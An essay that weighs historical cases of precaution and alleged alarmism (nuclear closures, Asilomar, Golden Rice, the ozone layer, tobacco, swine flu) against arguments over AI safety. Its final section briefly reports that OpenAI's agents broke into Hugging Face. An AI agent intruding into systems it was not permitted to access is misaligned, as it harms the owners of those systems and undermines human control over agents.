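Critics of safetyism often cite nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Germany shut almost half of its reactors at once and set a date for closing the rest. The last three stopped on 15 April 2023. *It is official*, an analysis from the Polish research institute OSW, traces the policy back to 2002, so fear of another Fukushima was not the only reason for the closures.

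Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, estimated what the closures cost. They used hourly power-plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how the electricity system would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power, and coal smoke kills people. In their first version, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, they estimated 1,100 deaths a year and a total cost of about $12 billion a year. Deaths made up more than 70 per cent of that cost, so each was valued at at least $7.6 million. In the published version, they lowered the cost estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it still from deaths.

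Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers could justify the closures only by greatly overestimating the risk or the cost of an accident. A rough calculation supports them, though it relies on a small sample of accidents and ignores radioactive waste. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,000 years, and two accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, had released very large amounts of radiation. At that rate ten reactors, about as many as Germany had closed by the end of 2017, would have one such accident in 700 years. At €3 billion a year, the closures would cost €2.1 trillion over that time, more than ten times what the Japanese government expected Fukushima to cost.

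Campaigners on both sides make bolder claims. WePlanet (2026), a group critical of the phase-out, puts the toll at 24,000 early deaths, well above what 1,100 a year would add up to. It assumes that fossil fuels replaced almost all the lost nuclear power, whereas Jarvis and colleagues found that imports also replaced some of it. Beyond Nuclear's *Germany's last nukes shut down* dismisses as propaganda the idea that the closures raised coal use. Germany did burn far less coal in 2023 than in 2011, because wind and solar power had grown quickly. But it would have burned even less if it had also kept its reactors, and burning the extra coal caused the deaths.

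Japan took all its reactors out of service after the Fukushima accident and burned imported fuel instead, which raised electricity prices. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people then used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. Prices had risen more in regions that relied more on nuclear power, which helped to separate the effect of prices from that of the weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

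They compared this with the accident itself. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the Cato Institute's summary of their study, gives an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation. Officials in Fukushima have since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships of displacement, but the national estimate of deaths from high prices is still about twice as large. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, a revised version of the study, has a more cautious title and presents the result as a previously undocumented health benefit of nuclear power.

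The comparison is striking but slightly off the point, because closing reactors could only prevent future accidents, not the one that had already happened. In 2011 Japan had good reason to fear another, since a tsunami had just shown that at least one plant was badly protected. A short closure for inspections is therefore much easier to defend than one lasting years. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths by helping old and poor people with their heating bills, whatever it did about the reactors.

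Even so, these two studies are the best evidence critics have that caution can cause deaths. They provide figures to support Cass Sunstein's objection that avoiding one risk creates others. Few people would think to blame these deaths on a safety policy.

### The warnings that Fukushima's owner ignored

The disaster that caused these closures also followed an unheeded warning. In 2008 engineers at Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site. Its defences were designed for waves of less than 6 metres. Managers asked for more study and built no new defences. The tsunami three years later was about as high as the engineers had calculated.

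The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 metres. Its designers had insisted decades earlier on building it nearly 15 metres above the sea. It shut down safely, and local people whose homes the tsunami had destroyed took shelter inside. Onagawa supports both the critic's argument that nuclear power is safe and the advocate's argument that it is worth preparing for the worst.

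American companies also became more careful after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, circulates reports of mistakes and tells chief executives how their plants compare with others. Cooperation was in the companies' own interest, because another accident at one plant could have closed them all. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s, partly because they broke down less. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 61 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear power. Worries about climate and energy prices helped, but such support would have been unlikely if reactors had kept melting down.

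Critics who also blame fear for the collapse of reactor building in America are only partly right. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examine the claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. In September 1974 American utilities had 191 nuclear projects planned or under way. Fourteen months later, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, they had postponed 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Hansen and Tickner also cite the rising cost of nuclear power in the 1980s as an economic cause separate from fear, but that cost rose partly because of new safety rules and the delays they brought.

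### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that inserted genes from tumour viruses.

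As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar on the Californian coast and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The riskier experiments required sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the participants agreed not to attempt a few kinds of experiment at all. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these rules into official guidelines in 1976.

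James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, soon decided that the letter had been a mistake and the danger was imaginary. Others thought the rules were too weak. Officials in Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a committee of ordinary residents studied it. The committee then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

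A team led by government researchers also tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The virus was far less infectious in that form than on its own. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and within a few years most experiments needed no special permission. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. Until then diabetics had used insulin from pigs and cattle, so the delay probably did them little harm.

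Most of the fears raised at Asilomar proved unfounded, but the precautions did little harm because the pause was short, the rules varied in strictness, and people kept checking whether they were needed. The organisers also missed a danger by keeping deliberate misuse off the agenda when the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to engineer germs for war.

### Golden Rice

Caution about genetic engineering did more harm when it came to food. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children in poor countries each year, and about half of them die within a year of going blind. Greenpeace and other groups opposed the rice, which they considered a distraction from better diets and a way of making engineered crops respectable. In 2016 more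 than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter telling Greenpeace to stop opposing it.

The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the best-known estimate of the loss from the delay in 2014. They calculated that India's government must have valued its concerns about the rice at $199 million a year or more over a decade to justify waiting, given what the rice could do for children's health. They also estimated that the delay lost India about 1.4 million years of life, which people sometimes misquote as 1.4 million lives. If each child who died lost 60 years, 1.4 million years would correspond to about 23,000 deaths.

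That would still be a terrible consequence of opposing a harmless grain, but the estimate assumes that farmers could have grown useful Golden Rice from the early 2000s. The first version contained very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the plants themselves were the main obstacle, because they yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. In one Indian variety, the inserted genes disrupted the plant's own genes and stunted its growth.

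Regulation may have made these problems worse. Authorities approve each gene insertion separately, so breeders had to choose one early and redo much of the work if it performed poorly. The science writer Ed Regis, in a 2019 book on Golden Rice, blames such rules more than he blames Greenpeace. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow the rice in 2021, but a court withdrew the permit in 2024, by which time the plants no longer had these problems. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is therefore probably too high for the decade they studied, but some of the loss was real, and it continued after they published.

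### The ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. The gases were popular because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. Molina and Rowland argued that the same stability would let CFCs drift intact up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. Ozone shields the ground from most ultraviolet light, so losing some of it would cause more people to get skin cancer.

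Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone to confirm Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs would destroy it. The aerosol industry sponsored an American tour by a British scientist who dismissed the theory as a scare. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, and said no such evidence existed. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. The alarm then faded, and the forecasts fell. The National Academy of Sciences had forecast an eventual ozone loss of about 16 per cent in 1979, but by 1984 it expected only 2 to 4 per cent, which seemed to support the charge that Molina and Rowland had exaggerated.

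In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over their station was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this. The cause was indeed chlorine from CFCs, but reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds made it destroy ozone much faster than expected. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production, and they later banned it almost completely.

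A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman calculated in 2009 that, if nobody had acted, the world would have lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The Environmental Protection Agency expects the Montreal Protocol to prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born before 2101. In most of the world, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

DuPont supported international limits on CFCs from 1986, and it stood to profit from selling the more expensive substitutes. That made it a "bootlegger" in Bruce Yandle's sense, a party that supports regulation because it gains from it, but the treaty was still right. The ban was so cheap partly because companies could sell substitutes. AI has no obvious substitute, so people who lost its benefits couldn't buy something else instead.

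edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists CFCs among the European agency's examples of warnings that governments ignored or heeded late. A 1994 book by Joseph Bast and two colleagues put ozone depletion among the false alarms. The agency is much closer to the truth, although it is hard to call a government negligent for banning spray cans seven years before anyone saw the hole.

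### Tobacco, oil and the charge of alarmism

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes companies that called a warning alarmist after their own experts had told them it was sound. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met to discuss experiments in which cigarette tar gave mice cancer. They hired a public relations firm, which advised them to pay for research and stress what scientists still disagreed about. One of the companies wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had broken a law against organised crime by deceiving the public for decades.

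Oreskes and Conway then follow a few physicists from one dispute to the next. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that questioned global warming. Fred Singer disputed the dangers of CFCs, second-hand smoke and greenhouse gases. Oreskes and Conway think ideology mattered more to these men than money. They had worked on weapons and rockets in the Cold War and feared that environmental rules were a step towards socialism. Critics who compare AI safety with Lenin's vanguard have a similar fear.

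Oil companies behaved much as the tobacco companies had. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes checked the forecasts that Exxon's scientists made between 1977 and 2003. Most proved accurate, and on average they predicted warming of 0.2 degrees a decade. At the time they were made, the company was telling the public that the science was too uncertain to act on.

This history is a good reason to ask who is paying when someone claims that a danger is exaggerated. It doesn't show that the critics of AI safety are wrong, or that they resemble the tobacco companies. Cigarette makers hid evidence that their product caused a particular disease, and nobody has shown that Marc Andreessen or David Sacks is hiding evidence that AI will kill people. The parallel fits the laboratories even less well, because Exxon kept its forecasts quiet while Anthropic and OpenAI announce theirs. An advocate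 who calls every sceptic a merchant of doubt is judging an argument by who is behind it, just as critics do when they dismiss a warning because effective altruists paid for it.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

People who want more precaution often cite a review that confirmed only four of 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner conducted the review, and the European Environment Agency published it in 2013. In 1999, Tickner had co-edited a book promoting the precautionary principle. The agency's first volume of case studies, published in 2001, covered only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received none they thought suitable.

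Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected cases that somebody had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the danger didn't exist.

| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Number of cases |
|---|---|
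| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The accusers considered only some of the dangers | 7 |
| Removing the danger would create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The total of four depends heavily on those conditions. The scare that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was false, and frightened British parents left their children unprotected. Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no government banned the vaccine. They class the evidence on genetically modified organisms as unsettled, although a 2010 European Commission review of 130 research projects had concluded that such crops are no riskier in themselves than ordinary ones. They put nuclear power among the cases where the accusers considered too few dangers, partly because it is expensive. But expense is not a danger to the public, and they don't take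 into account the danger from coal smoke.

If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to 20. The table also can't show whether governments overreacted to dangers that were real. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

The sample matters just as much, because most of the cases came from four publications by writers who thought society worried too much. One of them, Steven Milloy, is listed with 15 of the 88 cases. He had run a group that the tobacco company Philip Morris helped to create in 1993 to attack research on second-hand smoke as "junk science". The review is therefore good evidence that such writers often dismissed real dangers as false alarms. It can't show how often precaution is mistaken, because the cases aren't a random sample of safety rules. Hansen and Tickner go too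 far when they conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and PreventionWeb goes further by calling precaution "nearly always beneficial".

Even among the four false alarms, only two led to restrictions on a product, the kind of measure critics of safetyism complain about. These were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and a long reluctance to let companies sterilise food with radiation. In the third case, in 1971, American officials encouraged farmers to plant more corn because they expected a blight to return. The fourth was a vaccination campaign.

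The vaccination campaign was the most damaging mistake. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the flu of 1918, and three popular theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme in December after reports of 107 cases of a paralysing illness, six of them fatal. By then about 40 million people had received the vaccine.

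One of Ford's scientific advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials privately rejected this because distributing it would take too long once an epidemic had begun. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 the flu arrived before most of the vaccine did. But a stockpile in several cities, ready for use, would have kept the option open without injecting anyone. Nick Bostrom's advice to be ready for a late, short pause in AI development has the same appeal, but also the same weakness, because the signal may come too late.

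Regulators sometimes have a better option than banning a product or ignoring its danger. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon, can form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal. The Department of Agriculture let producers keep using nitrites, but made them use less and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Over the next twenty years, the nitrite left in American cured meat fell by four-fifths, though critics still list the episode as a health scare.

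### What these cases can't settle about AI

When precaution works, nothing happens, and people may conclude there was never any danger. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars before 2000 repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little broke. Some people think the repairs worked, and others think the problem was a myth. Countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so at least part of the money was probably wasted.

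Comparing what happens with and without a precaution can help show whether a danger was real and whether the precaution averted it. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the winter of 1976, even in countries that vaccinated nobody, so the vaccine can't explain its absence. Scientists measured chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica before the Montreal Protocol took effect, so that danger was real whatever happened afterwards. AI researchers have a method that researchers in those cases lacked, because they can run the same model in isolation with and without its safeguards. These tests can show whether a safeguard stops a model from helping a criminal, but not whether a pause in AI development prevented extinction.

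Both sides also choose convenient examples. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber chose nuclear power and fracking, President Trump chose climate change, and AI safety advocates prefer cigarettes and the ozone layer. Even a fair list of famous disputes would leave out the many technologies that nobody warned about. Some of these were harmless, but others were deadly, such as asbestos, which drew no warnings in its early years.

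AI also differs from the older cases in its speed. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only seven years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. That pace makes the Collingridge dilemma harder to escape, because a government may still be studying one generation of models when the next appears. But speed also helps in one way, because a company can change a model on its own computers within hours, whereas CFCs released in 1974 are still in the air.

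A repeat of Asilomar would be difficult because AI laboratories are companies with investors and rivals. Most of the biologists who stopped work in 1974 depended on public grants, published their results and had nothing to sell. The National Institutes of Health could withdraw funding from anyone who broke its rules. A government that wants AI laboratories to stop needs a law, a contract or their consent.

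The laboratories developing AI also issue many of the warnings about it. Tobacco and oil companies publicly denied the dangers of their products, so the people warning about them were outsiders with little to gain. Berg and his colleagues are the closest precedent for developers who warn about their own work. But Berg gave up his experiment before he asked anyone else to stop, whereas the AI companies have mostly kept building.

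| Case | Who warned | Who called it alarmism | What people did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Anti-nuclear movements; at Fukushima, the owner's own engineers | Supporters of nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors; Japan stopped its reactors for years | Extra deaths from coal smoke and cold; Fukushima itself was a missed warning |
| Recombinant DNA | The researchers themselves | James Watson, after first joining the warning | Scientists paused for months, then resumed under graded rules | The feared germs never appeared, and the delay did little harm |
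| Golden Rice | Greenpeace and allied groups | Its developers and many Nobel laureates | Governments approved it slowly; a Philippine court withdrew a permit | No known harm from the rice; children lost healthy years, but how many is uncertain |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Federal health officials | Ralph Nader's health group | The government vaccinated 40 million people | No epidemic came, and the vaccine probably injured some people |
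| CFCs | Molina and Rowland | Aerosol and chemical companies | The United States banned most uses in spray cans; a treaty later ended production | The ozone layer is recovering |
| Tobacco | Medical researchers | Cigarette makers | Governments acted weakly for decades | Millions of early deaths |
| Fossil fuels | Climate scientists, including some at Exxon | Oil companies and allied institutes | Governments set late and limited controls | The world warmed about as much as scientists had forecast |
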